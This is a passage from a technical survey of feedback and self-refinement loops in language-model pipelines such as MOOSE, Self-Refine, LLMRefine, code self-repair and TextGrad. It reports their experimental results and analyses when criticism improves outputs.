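| Full MOOSE | 2 | 3.579 | 3.250 | 3.342 |
| Full MOOSE | 4 | 3.750 | 3.197 | 3.368 |

Four rounds of present-feedback improved full MOOSE by about half a point on every scale. For novelty, full MOOSE finished 0.92 ahead of the single-prompt baseline, which scored 2.276. Present-feedback accounts for 0.46 of this lead, past- and future-feedback together for 0.36, and the division into modules for 0.11.

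Each of these averages comes from 76 ratings of 50 hypotheses. Novelty fell from 3.250 to 3.197 between two and four rounds, a total of four points across the 76 ratings, so the drop is not evidence that the extra rounds did harm. The rise of about half a point over the first two rounds is harder to attribute to chance, especially since the simpler version gained almost as much. The cause of the rise is less clear. Feedback from two of the three checkers calls for more content, so part of the rise may only reflect longer drafts.

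It is also unclear from these results why the gains level off. The proposer might have reached its limit, or the checkers might have run out of useful criticism. An experiment by An and Yang points towards the checkers. They replaced the scientist in MOOSE-Copilot with a language model that could see the published hypothesis and was instructed to give guidance without revealing it. They then measured recall, the share of the published hypothesis that the output recovered. With ordinary criticism, recall was 21.98% after one round and 20.99% after four. With stronger criticism, it rose from 23.10% to 26.96%. The stronger criticism may simply have leaked more of the answer, and An and Yang present their results as an upper bound on what real guidance could achieve. Still, later rounds could evidently improve the hypothesis when the criticism was good enough.

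### Self-Refine, an earlier loop

The best-known loop of this kind, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), is older than MOOSE. It uses one language model with three prompts to write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it. Worked examples in the prompts steer the model towards criticism that points to a particular phrase and proposes a fix. In one case, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop. The model criticises this as slow and suggests the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which the next version uses.

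Each round takes two calls, and the loop runs for at most four rounds. It can stop sooner if the criticism includes a signal that the draft is good enough. Unlike MOOSE's proposer, the model also sees every earlier draft $y$ and its criticism when it rewrites:

$$y_{t+1} = M(x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t)$$

Self-Refine already criticised several aspects of an output over repeated rounds, though Yang and colleagues list both features among MOOSE's advances over other feedback systems of the time, such as Reflexion. For an acronym, for example, Self-Refine scores pronunciation, spelling, connotations and relation to the full title. Yang and colleagues claim that MOOSE improves on Self-Refine by adding past-feedback, future-feedback and a design suited to inductive reasoning. Within present-feedback, MOOSE adds a separate checker for each aspect, a different choice of aspects, and literature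 for the novelty checker.

Madaan and colleagues tested three models on seven tasks. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | Preferred by a judge | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | Preferred by a judge | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Acronyms | Preferred by a judge | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Code readability | Well-named variables | 27.4% | 56.2% |
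| Sentences with up to 30 required concepts | Coverage of the concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Faster code | Programs optimized | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

Preference scores exaggerate the gains compared with the other measures, because a small but consistent improvement can win most head-to-head comparisons. Even so, Self-Refine clearly helped with tasks where a reader can easily see what is missing, such as a required word. It did almost nothing for mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems and so identified nothing to fix.

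Here too, the early rounds helped most. Averaged over the models, the share of programs optimized rose from 22.0% to 27.0% after one round, 27.9% after two and 28.8% after three. Over the same rounds, the score on the required-concepts task rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7.

Madaan and colleagues also ran a control that is missing from the MOOSE experiments. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite its programs without any criticism, and then with generic advice such as "make the code more efficient". The share of programs optimized was 23.9% for first drafts, 24.8% after rewriting without criticism, 26.0% with generic advice and 27.5% with specific criticism. A quarter of the gain thus came from rewriting alone. Differences this small could be partly due to chance, but the control matters for MOOSE because some of its improvement might also have come without the checkers. In the sentiment task,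 by contrast, rewriting without criticism failed completely.

When Self-Refine failed, it was usually because the criticism was wrong. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures and found that the criticism put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed the wrong fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the model mishandled good criticism. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, struggled with the rewriting as well, often repeating its draft or making up a conversation.

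### Keeping the last draft

MOOSE never compares a new draft with the one it replaces. In the paper on its successor, MOOSE-Chem, Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the refined hypothesis should be better, so the pipeline keeps it and discards the old one. The rising averages support this assumption for drafts in general, but they don't show how many individual drafts got worse.

Self-Refine also returns the last draft by default, but for acronyms Madaan and colleagues had it return the draft with the highest score, because improving one aspect often spoiled another. In their example, four successive acronyms scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The third was harder to pronounce and spell than the second, and the pipeline would have returned it if it had stopped there and kept the last draft. Choosing by score needs no extra calls, because the criticism already includes scores. MOOSE's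 checkers write only comments, so MOOSE would need another way to rank its drafts.

*MOOSE-Chem2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing comparison. Its pipeline makes one change at a time to a chemistry hypothesis and keeps the new version only if a language model prefers it to the old one. The search stops after three steps in a row without an improvement. This procedure alone recovered 16.6% of the components of published hypotheses. Merging the results of several searches raised the figure to 31.5%, and settling general questions before details raised it to 40.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute the low first figure to the search getting stuck when no single change looks like an improvement, even though a better hypothesis exists.

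Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *LLMRefine*, tested how strict the comparison should be. Their pipeline used a trained error detector, which marks the place, type and severity of each mistake and scores the draft accordingly. They compared three rules on translation, question answering and summarization:

- **Always accept** keeps every revision, as MOOSE does.
- **Greedy** keeps a revision only if it scores higher than the current draft.
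- **Simulated annealing** accepts a revision $c$ of the draft $y$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ e^{(s(c)-s(y))/(nT)}\right)$$

where $s$ is the score, $n$ is a constant and the "temperature" $T$ falls by 10% each round. A revision that scores at least as well as the current draft always passes. A worse one sometimes passes, though less often as the rounds go on.

After five rounds, simulated annealing had the best score on all six test sets, beating always accepting by 0.2 to 1.0 points. The greedy rule was ahead of always accepting on three test sets, behind on two and level on one. Overall it did no better, so the harm from a strict check can roughly cancel out the benefit.

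One of their translations shows why. The Chinese source is a complaint about waiting an hour and a half for a meal, but in the first English draft the meal is waiting. The greedy rule kept this draft for five rounds because rewordings with the same mistake got the same score and so did not count as improvements. Simulated annealing accepts ties, so it moved through several clumsy versions and reached "A meal took an hour and a half to arrive" in the fifth round.

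### Rewriting drafts that were already good

Because MOOSE's checkers criticise every draft, the proposer rewrites the good ones along with the bad. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are good, $r$ the probability that a rewrite repairs a bad draft, and $d$ the probability that it spoils a good one. A round increases the share of good drafts only if

$$(1-p)\,r > p\,d$$

With $r = 0.4$ and $d = 0.2$, rewriting every draft helps if fewer than two thirds of the drafts are good and does harm if more are. If $r$ and $d$ stayed the same, a loop that helped a weak model could make a strong one worse.

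Xu and colleagues saw such harm when they prompted the model to improve every English-to-German translation without telling it what was wrong. The average quality score fell from 83.1 to 78.9. The error detector had found mistakes in 465 of the 2,037 translations. Those barely changed, going from 77.0 to 77.1, so the other 1,572 must have lost about 5.5 points on average. When the pipeline left those 1,572 alone and gave specific criticism of the rest, the overall score rose to 83.5. The same vague prompt slightly improved the average for Chinese-to-English translations, so the harm is not inevitable.

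MOOSE's proposer at least receives specific comments, but the comments on a good draft may exist only because the checker had to write something. The novelty checker, for example, approved the blind-box hypothesis and then suggested four changes to it. The obvious remedy is to let the checker end the loop by approving a draft, as Self-Refine does. This works only if the checker can recognize a bad draft, and ChatGPT mostly could not when checking its own mathematics.

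## What makes feedback useful: models, tests and experts

When one model both writes a draft and criticises it, the criticism may add no new information. If $M_1$'s input doesn't mention the nut allergy, $M_1$ can review its menu repeatedly without finding a reason to drop the walnut cake. The missing fact has to come from an outside source, such as a guest, a document or a test.

### What criticism can add

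Let $z$ be a fact that the writer needs and does not have, such as the allergy. A model that criticises its own output works from the prompt $x$, the output $o_i$ and whatever it learned in training. The criticism $f_i$ also depends on chance, but chance has no connection with the allergy. Given the same training, a writer that already has $x$ and $o_i$ therefore learns nothing more about $z$ from $f_i$:

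$$P(z \mid x, o_i, f_i) = P(z \mid x, o_i)$$

Self-criticism can still help, because a model rarely works out everything its prompt implies. Noticing that a sentence lacks a required word is easier than writing a sentence that includes thirty required words, which may be why Self-Refine did so well on that task. In such cases, the criticism adds reasoning but no new information. Self-criticism helps less when checking an answer is as hard as producing it, since a model that misunderstood the problem the first time will probably misunderstand it again.

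Outside sources can supply facts, reasoning or both. Running a program shows what it does, which a model could in principle work out from the code, but a computer does it without mistakes. If the test also includes an expected output that was missing from the prompt, the result adds a new fact as well. A second model may know things that the first does not, or reason better. Retrieved documents add facts if they are relevant, but MOOSE's novelty checker received an irrelevant passage about language models with the blind-box hypothesis. A person can add knowledge of the subject and, if they are the user, of what the output is for.

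### A model reviewing its own financial answers

*FinLFQA* (Long, Hu et al., 2025) compares several of these sources on one task. Each of its 1,008 questions is about two companies' quarterly reports. The model must answer, cite the paragraphs that support the answer, and supply Python code for any calculation. In the refining version, the pipeline runs the code and gives the model the results, and the model then criticises and rewrites its own answer. The loop ends when the model finds nothing to correct or after a set number of rounds.

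GPT-4o graded the answers on a scale from 3 to 15. These are the average grades on 302 questions:

| Model | Single pass | Own feedback | Another model's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 (from Llama-3.3-70B) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 (from Llama-3.3-70B) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 (from Fino1-8B) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 12.1 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.1 | 12.0 | not tested |
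| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 13.5 | not tested |

(For Llama-3.2-1B, the first two grades come from the main results. In the table that compares kinds of feedback, that model's rows appear to have slipped by one.)

The three small Llama models all got worse when they revised using their own feedback. For the six larger models in the study, the grade changed by at most 0.2, which is negligible. The share of code that ran without an error did improve for most models, for example from 20.1% to 27.3% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 26.3% to 29.8% for GPT-4o. Code was also the only part of the answer for which the loop had an outside signal, because the pipeline had run it and returned the error messages.

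Feedback from another model helped two of the three small models. The adviser did not have to be larger. Fino1-8B has the same size and architecture as Llama-3.1-8B but has further training on financial data. Its feedback barely changed the overall grade but raised the F1 score for correct numbers from 27.0 to 30.9. Llama-3.2-1B gained nothing over a single pass, even when the adviser was 70 times its size. Long and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain capacity to use feedback at all.

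Feedback improved scores less than two alternatives did. Llama-3.2-3B scored 8.0 after advice from Llama-3.3-70B, but 8.9 with no feedback when it wrote the answer in one call and added the citations and code in another. Llama-3.3-70B scored 12.0 when it answered the questions itself.

Long and colleagues present their results as support for Huang and colleagues' earlier paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They cite it for the view that a model's feedback on its own reasoning does not improve the answer without an outside signal. Self-Refine's gain of 0.2 points in school mathematics also fits that view. Self-Refine's success with required words does not contradict it, because the view concerns reasoning. The "yet" in Huang and colleagues' title limits the claim to the models of the time. If a model becomes better at checking answers than at writing them,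 it can improve its work without outside help. The models in *FinLFQA* are much weaker than the best of late 2026, so its results cannot show whether that has happened.

### Repairing programs

Programs make it easy to study feedback because a computer can run them and report what went wrong. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested whether repairing a faulty program works better than writing a new one. They used Code Llama with 13 billion parameters and early-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models are long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still a good example of how to account for the computation that feedback uses.

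Their procedure has five steps:

1. A model writes $n_p$ programs from the description of the task.
2. The pipeline runs the programs on the task's tests and stops if one of them passes every test.
3. Otherwise, each failed program gets an error message or an example of an input for which its output was wrong.
4. A feedback model reads the task, the program and the message, and writes $n_f$ explanations of what went wrong.
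5. For each explanation, the first model writes $n_r$ repaired programs, which the pipeline also tests.

Olausson and colleagues call the result a *repair tree*, because the task branches into programs, each program into explanations, and each explanation into repairs. The total number of programs in the tree is

$$k = n_p + n_p\, n_f\, n_r$$

The baseline is $k$ fresh programs that the same model writes without feedback. Either method succeeds on a task if at least one of its programs passes all the tests. When one model wrote both the explanations and the repairs, it produced each explanation and its repair in a single call, so $n_r$ was 1.

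Counting only programs favours repair somewhat, because it leaves out the tokens used to write the explanations. Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison with the budget measured in total tokens and saw the same overall trends.

The tasks came from HumanEval and from APPS, a harder collection of problems from programming contests and job interviews. On a sample of 300 APPS problems, repair raised GPT-4's pass rate by up to 8% over generating the same number of fresh programs. (All these gains are relative, so 8% would raise a pass rate of 50% to 54%.) GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and only with many initial programs, although it gained up to 34% on the contest problems alone. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained up to 10%, and GPT-3.5, which had little room left to improve, gained up to 3%. These figures are for each model's best settings. With small budgets, repair was often no better than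 starting again, and sometimes worse.

GPT-4's pass rate on APPS clearly depended on how the pipeline divided its budget between drafts and repairs. The pass rate was 1.05 times the baseline for 20 programs with ten drafts and one repair of each, but 0.97 times the baseline for 22 programs with two drafts and ten repairs of each.

To see why, suppose half of all failed drafts are nearly right, and each repair of one of these succeeds 40% of the time. The other half rest on the wrong idea and cannot be repaired. One repair of a random failed draft then works with probability 0.2, so ten drafts with one repair each produce a working program with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Two drafts with ten repairs each succeed only about 75% of the time, despite using twice as many repairs in total. Ten repairs almost always fix a draft that is nearly right, but there is a 25% chance that both drafts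 rest on the wrong idea. Olausson and colleagues similarly explain that more drafts make it more likely that one is close enough to repair.

They also found it hard to predict when repair would work better than a fresh attempt. A model that repairs an easy program more often is also more likely to write it correctly from scratch, so the success rates of both methods rise together.

The tests help the baseline in a way that would not be possible in MOOSE. Olausson and colleagues define a correct program as one that passes the tests, so the tests can identify one with no risk of error. Fifty new hypotheses about blind boxes would be much less useful than fifty new programs, because no comparable test could identify the good ones.

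### Better explanations of the same failures

In these experiments the model always received the test results, so the weak point could be its explanation of them. Olausson and colleagues tested this by having a stronger model write the explanations while the weaker one still wrote the repairs. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explained Code Llama's failures, and GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's. In every pairing and at every budget, the weaker model did better with these explanations than with its own, and better than when it wrote the same number of new programs from scratch.

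That baseline consists of fresh programs from the weaker model, though. A developer paying for GPT-4's explanations could instead ask GPT-4 to write the program, which might work better, since Llama-3.3-70B did better when it answered the financial questions itself than when it advised a smaller model. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explanations matter than that strong models should advise weak ones.

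To get feedback for GPT-4 itself, Olausson and colleagues had 16 people write explanations for 40 of its failed programs, two for each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each of these 80 explanations, and another 25 from each of 80 explanations it had written itself. The table shows the share of repairs that passed the tests.

| Difficulty | GPT-4's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
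| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The advantage of human feedback over GPT-4's grew with problem difficulty, from about one and a half times GPT-4's rate on introductory problems to four times on competition problems. People rarely just supplied the code, as only 2 of their 80 explanations contained more than single-line expressions.

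Accuracy seems to account for most of the gap. Olausson and colleagues read the explanations quickly and judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 to be wrong, compared with 7 of the human ones. If a wrong explanation never leads to a working repair, correct explanations worked 56% of the time when GPT-4 wrote them and 58% when people did. The true rates are probably a little lower, because GPT-4 also saw the program and could sometimes have fixed it despite a wrong explanation.

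People also expressed doubt in 7 of their explanations, while GPT-4 never did. This could matter in a loop, because a confident but mistaken explanation gives the model no cue to look for another cause. Olausson and colleagues did not test this effect separately. They also did not record how long the participants took, so the study cannot show whether human explanations are worth the time they take.

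### An expert played by a language model

A computer can't quickly test a social-science or chemistry hypothesis, so the obvious outside source of feedback is an expert. Besides criticising hypotheses, a scientist using MOOSE-Copilot can supply an initial idea and choose which hypothesis to develop further. An and Yang measured how each of these interventions affected recall of the hypotheses in 51 published papers. A language model that could see the published hypothesis stood in for the scientist, as in their test of repeated criticism.

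| Intervention | Recall without it | Recall with it |
|---|---|---|
| An initial idea | 11.4% | 15.4% |
| The simulated expert, not the system, chooses the hypothesis to develop | 12.7% | 18.3% |
| One further round of choosing and ordinary criticism | 18.3% | 22.0% |
| One further round of choosing and "strong" criticism | 18.3% | 23.1% |

The largest single gain came from selection, which a filter can do without giving reasons. Criticism seems to have added a further gain, but each round of criticism also included another selection, which may account for some of the 3.7 or 4.8 points. An and Yang do not define strong criticism.

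These gains are an upper bound because a real scientist at this stage does not know the answer and can choose the wrong hypothesis or criticise the right one. The experiment shows that the system responds to good guidance, but not how good working chemists' guidance would be.

### Scores, written reports and measurements

Feedback from a good source can still leave out what a model needs to improve its output. In *GREP*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) varied how much of an evaluation they gave to the model that had to use it. GREP is an automatic evaluator of furnished rooms, in which GPT-5.6 Sol lists defects using measured distances and images of the room. An older model, GPT-4.1, arranged a fixed set of objects in each of five rooms and then revised each layout three times.

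One version of the loop asked GPT-4.1 to inspect the layout itself, without any evaluation. Another added scores for the room and for five aspects of it, such as collisions between objects. The fullest version also listed every defect, with a reason and measurements. In a music and games room, for example, one listed defect was that the piano bench stood about two metres from the piano, too far away for anyone to play from it. All three started from the same layouts, which scored 0.585 out of 1 on average.

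| Feedback | Average over three revisions | After the third revision | Revisions that changed anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.552 | 0.543 | 6 of 15 |
| Scores | 0.565 | 0.563 | 5 of 15 |
| Scores and written report | 0.626 | 0.676 | 15 of 15 |

A model can see from a low score that something is wrong but not what to move, and GPT-4.1 returned the same layout in ten of fifteen revisions. The same evaluator produced both the scores and the report, so they differ in how detailed they are, not in the quality of the evaluator.

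The size of the effect is much less certain. In one room, neither version without a report ever changed the layout, yet seven evaluations of that same layout gave scores from 0.403 to 0.608. The apparent decline without a report is therefore partly noise. Excluding this room reduces the report's lead over no feedback from 0.074 to 0.052. The same evaluator also wrote the reports and gave the scores, so GPT-4.1 may have learned from each report how to score well with that particular evaluator. The count of changed layouts does not depend on the evaluator's scores, but it shows only that GPT-4.1 reacted to the reports.

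GREP's other experiments suggest that a strong model may need less guidance of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.3 out of 100 when it placed the furniture in a single call, but 62.1 inside SceneWeaver, a pipeline that repeatedly reviews and revises its layouts. GPT-4.1 scored about 40 either way. The review loop may not have caused the drop, because SceneWeaver differs from a single call in other ways too, and Cao and colleagues had to switch off some of its abilities to keep the furniture fixed. Still, all four pipelines they tested lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, while two of them raised GPT-4.1's.

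Measurements can help a strong model when they tell it something that it could not easily calculate. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, built a system that looks for the equation behind a set of experimental data. Claude Opus 5.5 proposes equations, and a numerical program fits them to the data, works out how strongly the data support each one, and chooses the next experiment. The program then returns two kinds of feedback to Claude:

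- **Beliefs** include how well the data support each equation and the likely values of its coefficients.
- **Diagnostics** are the gaps between each equation's predictions and the measurements. If a straight line predicts too little at both ends and too much in the middle, for example, a curve may fit better.

Yuh and colleagues ran the system with both kinds of feedback, with each kind alone, and with neither. They used nine simulated tasks about enzyme reactions and five about forces and motion, each with three random seeds. On both sets of tasks, the final prediction error was lowest with both kinds and highest with neither. Either kind alone generally helped, but which one helped more depended on the tasks.

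This is a demanding test of feedback because even in the version with neither kind, Claude saw all the measurements and the equations that had survived the numerical comparison, and could in principle have worked out the diagnostics itself. The four versions started with the same data and equations, but each then selected its own experiments, so the results apply to the whole search rather than to the quality of any single proposal. The published curves show how much the runs varied but don't include a confidence interval for the difference between versions.

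In a separate experiment, Yuh and colleagues found that the numerical program was better than Claude at both choosing an equation and estimating its coefficients. They gave each the same data and the same twelve equations, one of which was correct. When Claude chose the equation, replacing its coefficient estimates with the program's fitted values reduced the average prediction error by 40%. Letting the program choose the equation too brought the reduction to 65%.

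On two of the four benchmarks, however, Claude did better than the program, picking the correct equation in 152 of 160 runs compared with the program's 142. On the other two, the program picked correctly in 42 of 57 runs and Claude in 20. Feedback from a calculation is exact about the quantity calculated, but how well the data support an equation is only a guide to whether the equation is true.

### Correct feedback that models do not use

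Good feedback also has to change what the model writes. In the study by Olausson and colleagues, 91% of the human explanations looked correct, yet 47% of the repairs based on human explanations failed, including 85% of those on competition problems. Some explanations may have been correct but too vague, and others may have required a change that GPT-4 could not make.

GREP's piano bench is a small example of the same thing. After the first report, GPT-4.1 moved the bench next to the piano, but with its back towards the keyboard. The next two reports listed the bench again, but GPT-4.1 did not fix it. The first report had also listed eleven other problems with blocked access or objects facing the wrong way, and one revision fixed them all. The number of collisions in that room stayed at ten in every round.

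*Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models resist outside feedback, a problem it calls feedback friction. The study ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes, but did not find the mechanism. Changing how the model sampled its answers helped only modestly. The paper suggests training instead, to make models more receptive to feedback and to improve the feedback itself.

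The two remedies address different factors. If a repair works only when the feedback is right and the model acts on it successfully, then

$$P(\text{repair works}) = P(\text{feedback is right}) \times P(\text{model uses it} \mid \text{feedback is right})$$

In the programming study, replacing GPT-4's explanations with human ones raised the first factor from 60% to 91% and left the second at a little under 60%. The success rate with human explanations was 53%, and perfect explanations would have raised it only to about 58%. Any further gain would have required a model that made better use of the explanations.

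## Past-feedback: waiting for downstream results before judging an earlier step

Nobody can tell whether an inspiration is good until a hypothesis uses it. The Wikipedia page on the herding effect is accurate and clearly written, but so are millions of other pages. It became valuable only when a hypothesis connected it to facial-recognition payment. A checker that read the page before then could spot errors in it, but would have little basis for predicting how the hypothesis proposer might use it.

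A more awkward case comes from MOOSE's run on blind boxes, where one of the six inspirations was a remark that the pandemic had shown how dangerous a lack of solid statistics can be. The remark looks irrelevant to toys in sealed boxes, but the hypothesis suggestor drew from it the reasonable idea that firms may hesitate to sell blind boxes because they lack conventional evidence that the method works. The proposer then built its draft on a different inspiration, so the idea was not used. Any judgment of the remark before these steps ran would have been a guess.

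Past-feedback postpones the judgment. In the definition by Yang and colleagues, module $M_i$ writes $o_i$, and the pipeline keeps running until a later module $M_j$ writes an output $o_j$ that depends heavily on $o_i$ and that a checker can judge directly. The checker's criticism of $o_j$ is ordinary present-feedback, $f_j$. Another module, written $F$ here, then works out what these three texts imply about $o_i$:

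$$f_i = F(o_i, o_j, f_j), \qquad j > i$$

Rewriting $o_i$ using $f_i$ requires rerunning every module that depends on $o_i$, so past-feedback makes sense only for outputs that a checker can't judge immediately.

### The outer loop

In MOOSE, $o_i$ is the list of titles that the inspiration title finder picks, and $o_j$ is the hypothesis. For each background, the loop runs as follows:

1. The title finder picks some titles. In the first round, it has no feedback to work with.
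2. Ordinary code fetches the passages, and the inspiration finder reads them.
3. The suggestor and the proposer produce a first draft, which then goes through the inner loop of checking and rewriting.
4. The pipeline adds the latest draft to the output list.
5. A module called Inspiration Feedback reads the titles, the latest draft and the checkers' latest criticisms, and writes criticism of the titles.
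6. The title finder picks new titles with the help of this criticism, and the pipeline returns to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, MOOSE moves on to the next background.

Every round's hypothesis stays on the output list, so a bad second round cannot destroy a good result from the first, whereas a bad rewrite in the inner loop can. This makes the list longer, and somebody still has to pick out the good hypotheses.

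The criticism in step 5 is one draft out of date. Each round of the inner loop ends with a rewrite, so after $N$ rounds the latest draft is $h_N$, but the latest criticisms, $f_{N-1}$, are about $h_{N-1}$. Suppose the last rewrite of the blind-box hypothesis adds the effect of disappointed customers, as the reality checker requested. Inspiration Feedback still receives the criticism that this effect is missing, and may attribute a flaw that no longer exists to the inspirations. Running the three checkers again on $h_N$ would fix this and would take three more calls.

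The published algorithm also gives the title finder the new criticism without its earlier titles. The title finder can therefore avoid repeating a bad title only if the criticism mentions that title.

With four rounds in the inner loop, another round of the outer loop takes at least 21 model calls, compared with four for another round of the inner loop. The outer loop has to find better inspirations fairly often to justify the extra calls.

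### Was the inspiration at fault?

A bad hypothesis does not prove that its inspirations were bad, because the proposer can also make a mess of good ones. Suppose 30% of inspirations are bad. Hypotheses fail 90% of the time when the inspiration is bad and 50% of the time when it is good. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the inspiration behind a failed hypothesis was bad is

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.27}{0.62} \approx 0.44$$

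A pipeline that blamed the inspiration for every failure would be wrong more often than right.

Suppose the present-feedback loop runs first and repairs many of the proposer's own mistakes, so that hypotheses from good inspirations fail only 20% of the time. The probability that a failure surviving several rewrites comes from the inspiration then rises to $0.27/(0.27 + 0.14)$, or about 0.66. This is a good reason to put the present-feedback loop inside the past-feedback loop, as MOOSE does.

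The improvement depends on the inner loop helping good inspirations more than bad ones. If it also cut the failure rate for bad inspirations from 90% to 60%, the probability that the inspiration is bad after one failure would rise only to 0.56. Writing several independent hypotheses from the same inspiration also gives better evidence. Even without the inner loop, the probability would rise from 0.44 after one failure to 0.58 if two out of two hypotheses failed, and to 0.71 if three out of three failed.

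Replacing the inspiration after a single failure can still be worthwhile, even though the inspiration is probably not at fault. An inspiration that has just led to a failure is bad 44% of the time, compared with 30% for a fresh one. The main danger is criticism that steers the title finder towards inspirations worse than a fresh draw, as happened when Yang and colleagues let ChatGPT write the feedback.

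### A fixed rule instead of feedback

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues explain that ChatGPT was not good enough at writing past-feedback. It tended to criticize the titles as not very relevant to the hypotheses or the background. The title finder then picked titles closely related to the background, and the hypotheses became less novel.

They therefore replaced ChatGPT's feedback with their own rule that less closely related titles are likely to lead to more novel hypotheses. All published past-feedback results come from this version.

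The rule is the same for every background and every hypothesis. In the notation above, $f_i$ no longer depends on $o_i$, $o_j$ or $f_j$, so there is no reason to wait for a hypothesis before applying it. A developer could put the rule in the title finder's first prompt and save an entire round. Yang and colleagues do not report trying this, so their experiments show what the rule does and leave open whether waiting for downstream results helps. (The out-of-date criticism did no harm in these experiments either, since the rule ignores all criticism.)

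GPT-4 judged the effect as follows, averaged over the rounds of present-feedback:

| Model used in MOOSE | Version | Validness | Novelty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Future-feedback only | 3.955 | 3.226 | 3.953 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Future- and past-feedback | 3.916 | 3.390 | 3.931 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Future-feedback only | 3.926 | 3.694 | 3.966 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Future- and past-feedback | 3.875 | 4.177 | 3.868 |

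Novelty rose by 0.16 with gpt-3.5-turbo and by 0.48 with Claude 3 Opus, while the other two scores fell slightly. Yang and colleagues suggest that past-feedback favoured novelty because the novelty checker was more negative than the reality checker. A simpler explanation is that the rule concerns only novelty.

The gain with Claude is large compared with the effect of present-feedback, which raised Claude's novelty score by only 0.07 over four rounds. But GPT-4's novelty scores are questionable. GPT-4 gave the published hypotheses in the dataset, which come from leading journals, an average of 3.380, while gpt-3.5-turbo with the rule scored as high and Claude 3 Opus scored far higher. GPT-4 probably gives high novelty scores to unusual combinations, whether or not they would impress a researcher.

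A separate comparison without any feedback is consistent with this. Hypotheses scored 2.957 for novelty when their backgrounds and inspirations were chosen at random, and 2.818 when gpt-3.5-turbo chose them. Choosing the inspirations by keyword search raised novelty to 3.364, and Yang and colleagues did not find those inspirations similar to the background either. Hypotheses from the model's own choices scored higher for validness and helpfulness. Without feedback, gpt-3.5-turbo seems to have picked inspirations too close to the background, and the rule corrected this.

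### A conflict in the expert scores

The experts' verdict on past-feedback depends on which part of the paper is right. According to the caption of the main table of expert scores, all the MOOSE hypotheses in it had been through repeated present-feedback. According to the appendix on how Yang and colleagues chose hypotheses for the experts, the ones from the version with only future-feedback had been through none. The relevant scores are these:

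| Version | Rounds of present-feedback | Validness | Novelty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-feedback only | 4 (caption) or 0 (appendix) | 3.645 | 3.105 | 3.303 |
| Future- and past-feedback | 4 | 3.750 | 3.197 | 3.368 |
| Future- and past-feedback | 0 | 3.224 | 2.737 | 2.855 |

If the caption is right, the first two rows are a fair comparison, and past-feedback raised every score by about a tenth of a point or less. The gain in novelty is a total of seven points across 76 ratings, which could easily be chance.

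If the appendix is right, the first and last rows are the fair comparison, and past-feedback lowered all three scores by 0.37 to 0.45. Novelty, for example, fell from 3.105 to 2.737.

The caption's account is more plausible in one respect. Under the appendix's account, future-feedback alone would have raised the experts' novelty score by 0.72, from 2.382, but it raised GPT-4's score by only 0.14. However, the appendix describes the selection in more detail and is explicit on this point. The June 2024 version of the paper contains both statements, so it is unclear which is correct. The experts' scores are not good evidence that past-feedback helped under either account.

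### Passing criticism back through a whole pipeline

MOOSE always sends past-feedback to the same module. In a longer pipeline, several modules might have caused the failure, and each may need different criticism. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) presents a general procedure for producing this criticism, modelled on *backpropagation*, the standard method of training neural networks. Backpropagation starts from the error in a network's final output and works backwards to calculate gradients, which measure how a small change to each number inside the network would affect the error. TextGrad replaces gradients with written criticism, or "textual gradients", an idea from earlier work on improving prompts.

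TextGrad treats a pipeline as a graph. Each text is a node, and if a module used text $v$ to write text $w$, a link runs from $v$ to $w$ and $w$ is called a *successor* of $v$.

The first is a feedback operator, $F(v, w, f_w)$, a prompt that gives a language model the text $v$, the text $w$ that came from it, and the criticism $f_w$ of $w$, and asks how to improve $v$. It has the same inputs as past-feedback in MOOSE. The prompt's wording does not depend on the task.

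Next comes a rule for texts with more than one successor. TextGrad collects the criticism from every place where the pipeline used the text:

$$f_v = \bigcup_{w \,\in\, \text{successors}(v)} F(v, w, f_w)$$

The union sign combines the criticisms into one list, without resolving any conflicts between them.

Finally, in an update step, a model rewrites the text $v$ using its criticism $f_v$. TextGrad can update a single output, as MOOSE does, or a module's prompt. Updating the prompt changes how the module handles every later input.

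The earlier dinner for six, with its menu of a roast, a gratin and a soufflé, illustrates the procedure on a chain of three modules. This time, $M_3$ writes the timetable from the shopping list, without the menu.

1. A judge reads the timetable and finds that it will not work. The first feedback call turns this verdict into criticism of the timetable, $f_3$: three dishes need the oven at seven o'clock, at different temperatures.
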